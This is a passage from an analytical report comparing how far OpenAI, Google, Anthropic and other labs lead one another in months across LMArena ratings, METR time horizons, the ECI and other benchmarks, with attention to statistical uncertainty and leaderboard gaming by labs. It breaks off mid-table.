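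Choosing the best of many scores inflates a rating even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest score will be partly luck. In simulations, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that they had picked the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Arena's figure is plausible, since with a margin of error of ±9 points, choosing the highest-scoring of 50 identical models would add about ten points on average.

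Eleven points is still more than half of Google's November lead over Anthropic, or about two months of progress at the average pace. The audit's own experiment shows how this can happen. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to Arena's leaderboard for image questions. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference was noise because the confidence intervals overlapped. That is true, but a lab that can choose which score to keep can use this noise to raise its rating.

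Private testing also lets a lab find the variant that voters like best, and that advantage doesn't fade. If a lab picks the most likeable of 27 variants, its rating overstates how far it has moved the frontier of capability. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimise for people's preferences, and someone choosing a chatbot might agree.

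The audit also found that data from the contests was unevenly distributed. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena put the share for open models at 40.9% and objected that the audit had left many out. The published audit also gives 8.9% to fully open-source models, which brings its total for open models to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users.

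More contests give a lab more prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data from Arena. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, the win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general exam, fell slightly. Arena pointed out that a language model, not people, had judged ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how much human votes would change. The result is still good evidence that a lab can improve at Arena's kind of prompt without improving in general.

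Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can break the chains of comparisons that the Bradley-Terry fit relies on, particularly while prompts are changing.

### Llama 4 and the rules since

A few weeks before the audit appeared, Meta had given a clear example of tuning for votes. Its experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the text board, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies of the one on the board. The site responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also released more than 2,000 of the contests, added the public version and promised to update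 its rules.

As newer models joined, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 95th by November 2026 and the public version of Llama 4 Maverick fell to 260th. An estimate of Meta's lag based on the experimental version's rank would have put the company far too close to Google.

Arena has since changed several rules. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to contests between models that appear often, which widened the error margins and produced more ties. In September 2025 it began marking an anonymously tested model's score as preliminary until the model had received enough new votes after its release. The preliminary label addresses scores that are high by chance, but not models tuned to win votes. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently, but in its reply Arena defended its policy of publishing results only for models the public can use.

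### Different boards, different leaders

Arena runs separate boards for different kinds of work, and no lab led all of them in 2026. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026), where users compare working websites, ranked Anthropic first in January, and Arena (2026) still ranked it first in June. Google narrowly led search in January, but Arena (2026) showed Anthropic well ahead by late March. Anthropic came closest to leading every board that month, ranking first in text, code, documents and search, while Google led in vision. By November Google led the text board, while Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) showed Anthropic far ahead on coding by agents.

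| Board | Date in 2026 | First | Best from another lab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web development | 12 January | Anthropic, 1,510 | OpenAI, 1,476 | 34 |
| Search | 12 January | Google, 1,213 | OpenAI, 1,210 | 3 |
| Search | 26 March | Anthropic, 1,254 | Google, 1,219 | 35 |
| Text | 22 November | Google, 1,527 | Meta, 1,512 | 15 |
| Coding by agents | 22 November | Anthropic, 1,487 | Google, 1,327 | 160 |

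Even within the text board, the leader depends on the type of prompt. On the same day in November, Arena (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for creative writing.

The agent boards score models on signals from user sessions instead of votes between pairs of answers. When Arena launched the boards in June 2026, it explained that it randomly assigns a model to each session in which a user gives an agent a job. The signals include whether the user marks the task as a success, praises or complains about the work, and accepts the agent's corrections. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because no model gets easier jobs on average. But the formula that converts rating points into a chance of winning votes doesn't apply to the 160-point gap on the Coding Index.

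The size of that gap also depends on how Arena combines the signals and whether the comparison limits cost. The index combines task completion with praise, response to corrections and reliable use of the command line. On task completion alone, Anthropic's best model was only 43 points ahead of Google's. Fable 5.2, which led the index, typically took an hour and cost $33 per task, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon took 13 minutes and cost less than $5. Among models that cost under $10 per task, Anthropic's lead over Google was 53 points.

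Arena introduced this index only on 18 November, so there is no trend to use for converting the gap into months. Its earlier overall agent board measured how much a model improved results compared with the average model. On 13 August, Arena (2026) had Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by 1.3 percentage points. By the autumn, the gap in Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* was 5.2 points. Both labs had released new models in between, but the measure had also changed. Arena had revised two signals to credit avoiding mistakes as well as fixing them, and the average covered a different mix of models.

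## Task time horizons

Arena's votes show which answer people prefer, but not how much work a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures this work in hours. The frontier horizon has grown roughly exponentially for years, so a lead in horizon is fairly easy to convert into months.

### From test results to a horizon

METR's original set had 170 tasks, and the larger set it adopted in January 2026 has 228. The tasks range from one-step jobs that take a person a few seconds to research problems that take more than eight hours. A program grades each attempt as a success or a failure.

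METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times professionals took to complete it, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the average. It compares these professionals to new hires, because they have the skills but don't know the project. If too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the task lengths are such estimates.

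Running a model several times on each task adds less information than one might expect, because the model tends to succeed every time or fail every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of runs, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The precision of a horizon estimate therefore depends mostly on the number of tasks.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the length of the task:

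log-odds of success = β × ln(h ÷ t)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. For an 80% success rate the odds must be four to one, so

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour and 10 minutes. These imply a slope of about 0.6, so halving the length of a task raises the model's odds of success by about half.

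### From horizons to months

Suppose the frontier horizon doubles every four months. A model with an eight-hour horizon is two doublings ahead of a model with a two-hour horizon, so it leads by eight months. In general:

lead in months = doubling time × log2(horizon A ÷ horizon B)

This is the trend-equivalent gap measured in doublings instead of points. METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months in its 2025 paper, which covered models back to 2019. In January 2026 METR estimated 4.3 months for models released since 2023, and in November Kinniment and colleagues estimated about 3.6 months.

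Anthropic's Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12.0 hours, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has one of about 5.9 hours. The ratio is 2.03, or 1.02 doublings. Anthropic's lead is therefore 3.7 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 7.2 months if it doubles every seven. The shorter estimate is more sensible because both models came out well after growth sped up.

OpenAI's later progress gives a rough check. In June 2026, METR measured a horizon of 11 hours and 18 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, 6% shorter than Opus 4.6's. By this measure, OpenAI had almost caught up four to five months after Opus 4.6 came out.

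METR's published intervals make Anthropic's lead look much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The table shows how Anthropic's lead varies across that interval, with GPT-5.2 fixed at 5.9 hours.

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Lead at a 3.6-month doubling | Lead at a 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | −0.6 months | −1.1 months |
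| 12.0 hours | 3.7 months | 7.2 months |
| 66 hours | 12.5 months | 24.4 months |

GPT-5.2's horizon is uncertain too. One of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says the error has usually been a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models. If the errors for two models were unrelated, a factor of two on each would make the lead uncertain by about five months in either direction.

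But these errors are partly shared, as on the ECI, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and both models attempt the same ones. METR's author says the error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller", but still sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, since a 20% difference is about one month of progress. METR calculates each model's interval separately. A proper interval for a lead would come from drawing many random samples of the tasks and calculating the ratio of the two models' horizons in each.

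### Which success rate

In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon that METR had published, but its 80% horizon was five minutes shorter than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Tasks and date | Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Original set, late 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 53 min | 32 min |
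| Larger set, early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min |
| Larger set, early 2026 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 3 h 57 min | 41 min |
| Larger set, early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 h 57 min | 43 min |
| Larger set, spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Larger set, spring 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min |

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, Anthropic was 2.7 months ahead of OpenAI in December at a 50% success rate and 0.9 months behind at 80%. When METR tested the same models on its larger set of tasks, their 80% horizons were almost identical.

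The spring figures show a bigger reversal. Anthropic led Google by 3.7 months at the 50% success threshold, but Google led by 1.3 months at 80%. Opus 4.6's success rate falls more slowly than that of Google's model as tasks get longer. According to the fitted curves, the two models do equally well on tasks that take a person a little over two hours, where each succeeds about 74% of the time. Opus 4.6 does better on longer tasks and worse on shorter ones, so the lead passes from Anthropic to Google when the threshold rises above about 74%.

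A user who can easily check the result and try again might care most about the 50% horizon. For work where mistakes have serious consequences, even an 80% success rate is too low, but METR can't measure horizons at much higher rates. One METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

There is some reason to doubt these reversals. METR estimates only two numbers for each model, h and β, so results on very short tasks affect the curve at long ones. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but removing the failures on short tasks made the curve steeper, so the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine while the 80% horizon nearly doubled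 to over two hours. The lower 50% horizon would have reduced Anthropic's lead over GPT-5.2 from 3.7 months to 2.2.

METR also tried giving all models the same slope, which predicted results on unseen tasks better than any other method it tested. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that a shared slope does better on nearly all their measures of accuracy. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the same lab leads at both thresholds, by the same number of months. Models may still differ in how well they handle long tasks, but METR's task set is probably too small to measure those differences well. A lab that leads at one threshold and trails at the other should probably count as roughly level.

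### Missing models and the 16-hour ceiling

METR doesn't test every model. In the spring of 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. The missing GPT-5.5 result affects the estimate of how long OpenAI took to catch up with Opus 4.6. On the available results, OpenAI nearly matched Opus 4.6 in June. But GPT-5.5 came out in April and may have matched it then, less than three months after Opus 4.6 was released.

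Results also arrive late. A test takes at least one or two weeks, partly because people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated, and publication can take much longer. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, but METR didn't publish the model's time horizon until 4 February. In January, METR's chart still showed Anthropic in first place with Opus 4.5. The February figures put GPT-5.2 at 6 hours and 34 minutes and Opus 4.5 at 5 hours and 20 minutes, so OpenAI had already been about a month ahead.

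By May 2026 the best models were reaching the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "likely at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The test had few long tasks and none over 30 hours, so it couldn't show where a model that strong would start to fail. Because the 16-hour estimate is a minimum, the lead of about five months it implies over GPT-5.2 is also a minimum. The model's 80% horizon was still within the measurable range, at three hours and six minutes. That was about twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's, a lead of 3.8 months.

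METR added harder tasks in November, which let it measure longer horizons. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, though models did much worse on tasks that needed research judgement. Newsroom America describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates, so a lead at these longer horizons relies more heavily on guesses about how long people would take. Dividing a horizon from the new set by one from the old set would also mix results from two different tests.

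### Errors that cancel between labs

The people METR timed may have been slow. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR recruited many of them through its own staff's contacts, paid them by the hour and often gave them unfamiliar work. When METR had people fix problems in its own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired professionals.

If every task length is overestimated by a factor of five, so is every horizon. The corrected horizons would be 2.4 hours for Opus 4.6 and 1.2 hours for GPT-5.2. Their ratio and the doubling time would not change, so Anthropic's lead would still be 3.7 months.

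Witkin responds to this kind of defence by arguing that the errors aren't uniform. An expert can't save much time on a task that takes an outsider a minute, but might save a lot on one that takes an outsider ten hours. Correcting for this would reduce the time estimates for longer tasks more than for shorter ones, so time horizons would appear to grow more slowly.

Even then, a lead measured in months may not change. Suppose the correction halves every distance on the logarithmic scale. The gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 shrinks from one doubling to half a doubling, but each doubling now takes 7.2 months instead of 3.6, so the lead is still 3.7 months. The lead stays the same only if the correction shrinks the part of the scale between the two models by the same proportion as the part used to estimate the doubling time.

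*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, tested some of these errors. METR treats each task length as exact, while the reanalysis allowed for the small number of people timed, their failed attempts and the tasks that nobody completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, which would change a 3.7-month lead by less than 0.4 months. The horizons themselves changed much more, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, when the reanalysis assumed a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people.

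Applying that factor to only one lab would change the lead by 4.3 months. But all the models are measured against the same human times, so most of the error cancels. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if one lab's model got the smallest increase and its rival's got the largest, the lead would change by only about 0.7 months.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the measured times for hard tasks are shorter than they would have been for the people who did the easy ones. Correcting this would lengthen the times for the hardest tasks and could shorten the estimated doubling time.

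Errors that affect only the longest tasks distort estimates of a current lead more. METR found that four out of five expert estimates were within about a factor of four of the true length. Many tasks probably rank among the longest because their lengths were overestimated. METR's rough correction for this noise cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to seven hours and 38 minutes, but had little effect on models before Opus 4.5. Anthropic's lead would fall to 1.3 months if GPT-5.2's horizon stayed the same, but that horizon would probably fall somewhat too. METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

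Some errors favour a single model, so they don't cancel when models are compared. Removing the public tasks, which make up about 15% of METR's total, changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. If GPT-5.2's horizon stayed the same, Opus 4.6's lead over it would be about one month.

Almost all the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar problems elsewhere, so the high scores are probably genuine. Even so, more than two of the 3.7 months depend on those few tasks.

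Equal ratios don't always represent equal gains either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI models and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30. A small improvement can therefore move a model's time horizon across most of that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This effect mainly exaggerates leads between models from 2023 and 2024, whose 50% horizons were between two and 30 minutes.

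The doubling time is also less certain for the present than for the past. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the data and finds that they describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. If growth is still speeding up, today's leads are shorter than the average doubling time suggests.

### Horizons in real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions, automatic grading and few chances to make an irreversible mistake. METR rated its original tasks for messiness, and Witkin notes that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. METR also found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

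In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam compares a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours in September with the horizons for the companies' internal work, and puts it at 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that models have an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and about nine minutes on Google's.

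The 26.7 hours is an estimate converted from ECI scores, not a METR measurement. It is almost as long as the 27 hours METR reported in November for 50% success. For the leading models of early 2026, METR's 80% horizons were between a quarter and a tenth of their 50% horizons. Applying those fractions to 27 hours gives roughly three to seven hours, which is 13 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes rather than 133 times.

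The gap also shrinks at a lower success rate. In data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), coding agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI's internal 50% horizon is therefore probably between two and three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

Naam records three replies from critics, including that the ECI may not be the best measure to convert and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. Anthropic's Fable 5 had the highest ECI on 1 September, so the ratio of 133 probably compares an Anthropic model on a benchmark with OpenAI's models at work. When Naam compared each company's internal figure with that company's own models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The drop partly supports the critics,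 but an Anthropic lead can't explain the gap that remains when OpenAI's models are compared with themselves.

The third reply is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. If a tenth of them are, a model needs to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. For a model with a slope like Opus 4.6's, that would cut the 80% horizon by more than two thirds and the 50% horizon by less than a third. Impossible tasks could therefore explain some of the gap at 80%, and why it is smaller at 50%.

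Differences in human speed may explain more. METR found a five-to-18-fold difference between insiders and outsiders working on its own software. If OpenAI counts the time its own researchers would need, then by that ratio a 12-minute job could take one of METR's outsiders between one and three and a half hours, which is fairly close to the three to seven hours estimated from METR's results. METR compared only a few tasks, though, and the ratio could be quite different at OpenAI.

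In September, an earlier OpenAI post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), said the company had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system with a 12-minute horizon could still do this, because it can complete some very long tasks while failing one short task in five. The post gives no success rate for the longer tasks, so it is weak evidence against Naam.

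Naam is probably right that a 27-hour benchmark horizon doesn't mean a company can give a model 27-hour jobs. But this changes the labs' leads in months only if messy work shortens some labs' horizons by a larger factor than others'. That would happen if one lab's models handled vague instructions or unfamiliar code better. METR's main tasks hardly test either ability.

The internal figures can't yet settle that. OpenAI's 12 minutes is a third longer than Google's nine, which would be a lead of 1.5 months if horizons double every 3.6 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. If horizons in real work double only once a year, the same ratio is a lead of five months. Staff at the two companies also give their models different tasks, which may explain some or all of the difference.

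## The same labs on different metrics at three dates

The tables below show how the choice of metric changes a lead by comparing OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on several metrics at the end of June 2025, at the end of February 2026, and in October and November 2026. Each cell gives the lab's best released model with a score on that metric, then the lab's lead over the next lab or its lag behind the leader, in months. A dash marks a missing value.

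The ECI scores for the first two dates come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data. A 14-point gap on the ECI counts as one year. A doubling of METR's time horizon counts as four months in 2025 and 3.6 months in 2026, in line with METR's estimates for recent models.

### June 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro

| Metric | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | o3-pro, 147.5: leads by 1.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June), 145.8: 1.4 behind | Claude Opus 4, 143.0: 3.8 behind |
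| METR, 50% horizon | o3, 92 min: leads by 0.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June), 39 min: 5.0 behind | Claude Opus 4, 80 min: 0.8 behind |
| METR, 80% horizon | o3, 20 min: tied | — | Claude Opus 4, 20 min: tied |
| Artificial Analysis index | Level with Google | Level with OpenAI | — |
| Arena, text | Behind Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: first, margin missing | Behind Google |

Google ranked first in the arena, level with OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index, a little behind on the ECI and five months behind on METR's tasks. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, the METR lag is nearly nine months. Google was also 2.4 months ahead of Anthropic on the ECI but 4.1 months behind it on METR's tasks.

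The version of the model matters here. METR tested the June preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Epoch AI scores three versions separately, at 144.6 for March, 143.0 for May and 145.8 for June. The March version was two months behind o3, which scored 147.1. The June version was only one month behind, so using the same version on both metrics makes them disagree more. (The drop in May is small enough to be noise.)

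Other tests suggest that Gemini's weakness was in software. It was well ahead of o3 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it scored only 59.6% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. A rough conversion of that score gives a time horizon of about 50 minutes, which is closer to METR's estimate of 39 minutes for Gemini than to o3's 92 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian found that time horizons of two to 30 minutes exaggerate gaps. Both 50% horizons are above that range, so this effect doesn't explain Google's lag. The 80% horizons of 20 minutes are within it, so the tie between OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence that the two were equally capable.

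Google's lag behind o3, measured by time to match, was seven months on both metrics. No Google model equalled o3 on the ECI or in METR's published results until Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, which scored well above o3 on both. Google released only one much stronger model in that period, so its release schedule determined the lag on either metric.

The estimated lead also depends on the date of the table. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and its time horizon of 110 minutes put xAI a month ahead of OpenAI on METR's tasks, but on the ECI, Grok 4 was half a month behind OpenAI's o3-pro. On 7 August, OpenAI's GPT-5 took first place on both metrics.

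### February 2026: two models released on one day

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks later.

| Metric | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2: leads by 1.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 154.6: 1.4 behind | Claude Opus 4.6, 155.0: 1.1 behind |
| METR, 50% horizon | GPT-5.2, 5.9 h: 3.7 behind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5.8 h: 3.7 behind | Claude Opus 4.6, 12.0 h: leads by 3.7 |
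| METR, 80% horizon | — | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1 h 30 min: 1.3 ahead of Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, 1 h 10 min: 1.3 behind Google |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.0 | — | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57: margin missing | — |
| Arena, text (March) | Behind Anthropic | Behind Anthropic | First, margin missing |

Anthropic was a month behind OpenAI on the ECI and almost four months ahead on METR's 50% horizon. Measured by time to match, each lab was about four months behind the other on one of the two metrics, counting from the same day. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, was the first Anthropic model to pass GPT-5.3 Codex on the ECI, 3.7 months after GPT-5.3 Codex was released. On METR's tasks, OpenAI took four to five months to almost match Opus 4.6.

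Both lags could be too long. Claude Opus 4.7 came within 0.3 ECI points of GPT-5.3 Codex in April, which counts as a match under Epoch's one-point tolerance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which METR hadn't measured, might have matched Opus 4.6 the same month.

The metrics also rank OpenAI's own models differently. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 2.9 points higher than GPT-5.2 on the ECI, or two and a half months of progress, but had a shorter time horizon in METR's February results. The table therefore uses GPT-5.3 Codex for the ECI and GPT-5.2 for METR.

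METR also revised its figures that March. Fixing a modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14.5 hours to 12, a drop equal to a month of progress. Anthropic's lead over GPT-5.2 fell by only 0.4 months, because GPT-5.2's horizon fell too.

The gap between the metrics grew in April, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated that an early version had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which put it at least five months ahead of GPT-5.2, but it had no general ECI score. Among models with an ECI score at the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's best model by 5.8 points, or five months.

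Depending on the metric, Anthropic was five months ahead or five months behind. Much of this difference arises because the metrics cover different models. Mythos Preview has a score only on METR's tasks, and GPT-5.5 Pro has one only on the ECI. A table restricted to models with both scores would leave out each lab's strongest model.

### How far each lab was from the trend

Another approach is to compare each lab with the frontier's long-run trend. A line that rises 15 ECI points a year fits the frontier well from April 2024 to February 2026. A lab is ahead of this trend on a given date if its best model at the time scores above the line. The table gives each lab's best and worst positions over the period.

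| Lab | Closest to the trend, or furthest ahead | Furthest behind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead (December 2024) | 5.7 months (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 months ahead (May 2024) | 7.2 months (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 month behind (July 2025) | 11.5 months (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 months behind (February 2025) | 7.1 months (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 months behind (January 2025) | 11.9 months (December 2024) |
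| Alibaba | 3.3 months behind (July 2025) | 10.0 months (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 months behind (July 2024) | 17.8 months (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 months behind (July 2024) | 19.5 months (February 2026) |

Anthropic was at best 1.2 months behind the trend, while OpenAI was at times 1.6 months ahead of it. But Anthropic's figures of 7.1 and 1.2 months behind both date from February 2025, when the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved the company from one to the other in a day. Between releases, a lab falls a month further behind every month, even if its research is going well. Frequent releases therefore make a lab look steadier on this measure.

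By April 2026, Meta had a model, Muse Spark, that scored 152.6, six months behind the trend that Epoch AI fitted later that year. Meta's earlier figure of 19.5 months partly reflected how long it had gone without releasing a strong model.

A lag behind the trend is also different from a lag behind the leader. On Epoch's later trend line, OpenAI led at the end of February 2026 but was still a month and a half behind the trend. Anthropic was 2.6 months behind the trend and Google 2.9.

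Anthropic was ahead of the trend on METR's tasks in February. Cotra, a researcher at METR, had written in January that the long-run trend implied a frontier time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and her own median forecast was 24 hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 reached about five. If Opus 4.5 was on the trend and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, the trend was at eight and a half hours when Opus 4.6 came out, and Anthropic was nearly two months ahead.

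### October and November 2026: a different leader on each metric

In September, GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's top model on the ECI and Claude Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164, which gives OpenAI a lead of 1.7 months. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports the opposite order on the Artificial Analysis index, with Fable 5.1 at 66 and Astra at 61. That index rises by roughly two points a month, so Anthropic was about two and a half months ahead on it.

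On Epoch's subject scales, Lee reports a record 170 for Astra in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. At the general pace of 14 points a year, that 3-point gap put OpenAI 2.6 months behind in software, even though it led overall.

Even within software, the leading model depends on the metric. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra seven points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line tasks. On the firm's coding agent index, Fable 5.1 led Astra 70 to 67, according to MindStudio.

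All three labs then released new models. The next table counts two points on the Artificial Analysis index as one month, as before, and five to six Arena rating points as one month.

| Metric | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, October | GPT-6 Astra, 166: 0.9 behind, effectively tied | — | Claude Opus 5.5, 167: leads by 0.9, effectively tied |
| Artificial Analysis index 5.0, 28 October | GPT-6 Astra, 57: 1.0 behind | Gemini 4 Carbon, 59: leads by 0.5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58: 0.5 behind |
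| Arena, text, 22 November | At most 1,493: about 6 or more behind | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527: leads Meta by about 3 | Claude Opus 5.5, 1,507: 3.5 to 4 behind |
| GDPx, 26 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, 19.3%: first | Gemini 4 Carbon, 10.9%: fifth | Claude Fable 5.2, 16.4%: second |
| METR, 50% horizon | — | — | — |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each come first on at least one metric. The one-point gap on the ECI is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't count as a lead. Anthropic and OpenAI remained close in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) lists those two models as the highest on the ECI. Epoch AI gave them and four other models tasks from its own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

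GDPx is a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, with 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law, biology and cybersecurity. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose fields where they expect frontier models to matter most and left out industries such as real estate. Opus 5.5 led with 12% when the benchmark came out on 1 November. By 26 November, OpenAI's newer model led with 19.3%.

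The GDPx gaps cannot be reliably converted to months, because the benchmark has less than a month of history. Google's 8.4-point gap equals little more than a month of progress at the pace since 1 November, but that pace reflects a burst of launches. OpenAI leads Anthropic by only about six tasks, which could easily be chance.

Refusals make the GDPx comparison harder to interpret. Kan and colleagues explain that safety filters sometimes stop Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored best in biology, probably because its rivals refused more often. A second GDPx ranking therefore excludes those three fields. The main ranking is a better guide to what customers can get done with the models, and the second is a better guide to the models' capabilities.

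The rankings differ most for OpenAI, which was first on GDPx but had no model in the top 15 on Arena's text board. Kan and colleagues noticed a similar contrast on social media, where people praised Gemini 4 Neon and criticised GPT-6.2 Astra. They argue that most people don't give the models problems hard enough to separate them, and that OpenAI's latest models are "extremely unpleasant to work with". That would also explain the low Arena ratings. But SemiAnalysis has an interest in presenting its own benchmark as the true ranking, and for many customers, being pleasant to work with is part of what makes a model good.

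The METR row is empty because comparable horizons for at least two labs, which are needed to calculate a lead, weren't available. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this mainly on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. The judgment compares two Anthropic models, so it doesn't measure Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

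METR's observations of Mythos 5.2 are from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before METR published them and Anthropic released the model on 9 November. Anthropic therefore had a version of the model in September, but an October table of released models would leave it out.

### Predicting one metric from another

If metrics mostly measured the same ability, we could predict a missing score from the ones we have. Epoch AI noted that when it launched the ECI, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. We can test this rule by predicting a rival model's horizon from an OpenAI model's horizon and the ECI gap between them. The table starts from o3 for Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from GPT-5 for Sonnet 4.5, and from GPT-5.2 for the other two.

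| Model | 50% horizon predicted from the ECI | METR's result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 53 min | 80 min |
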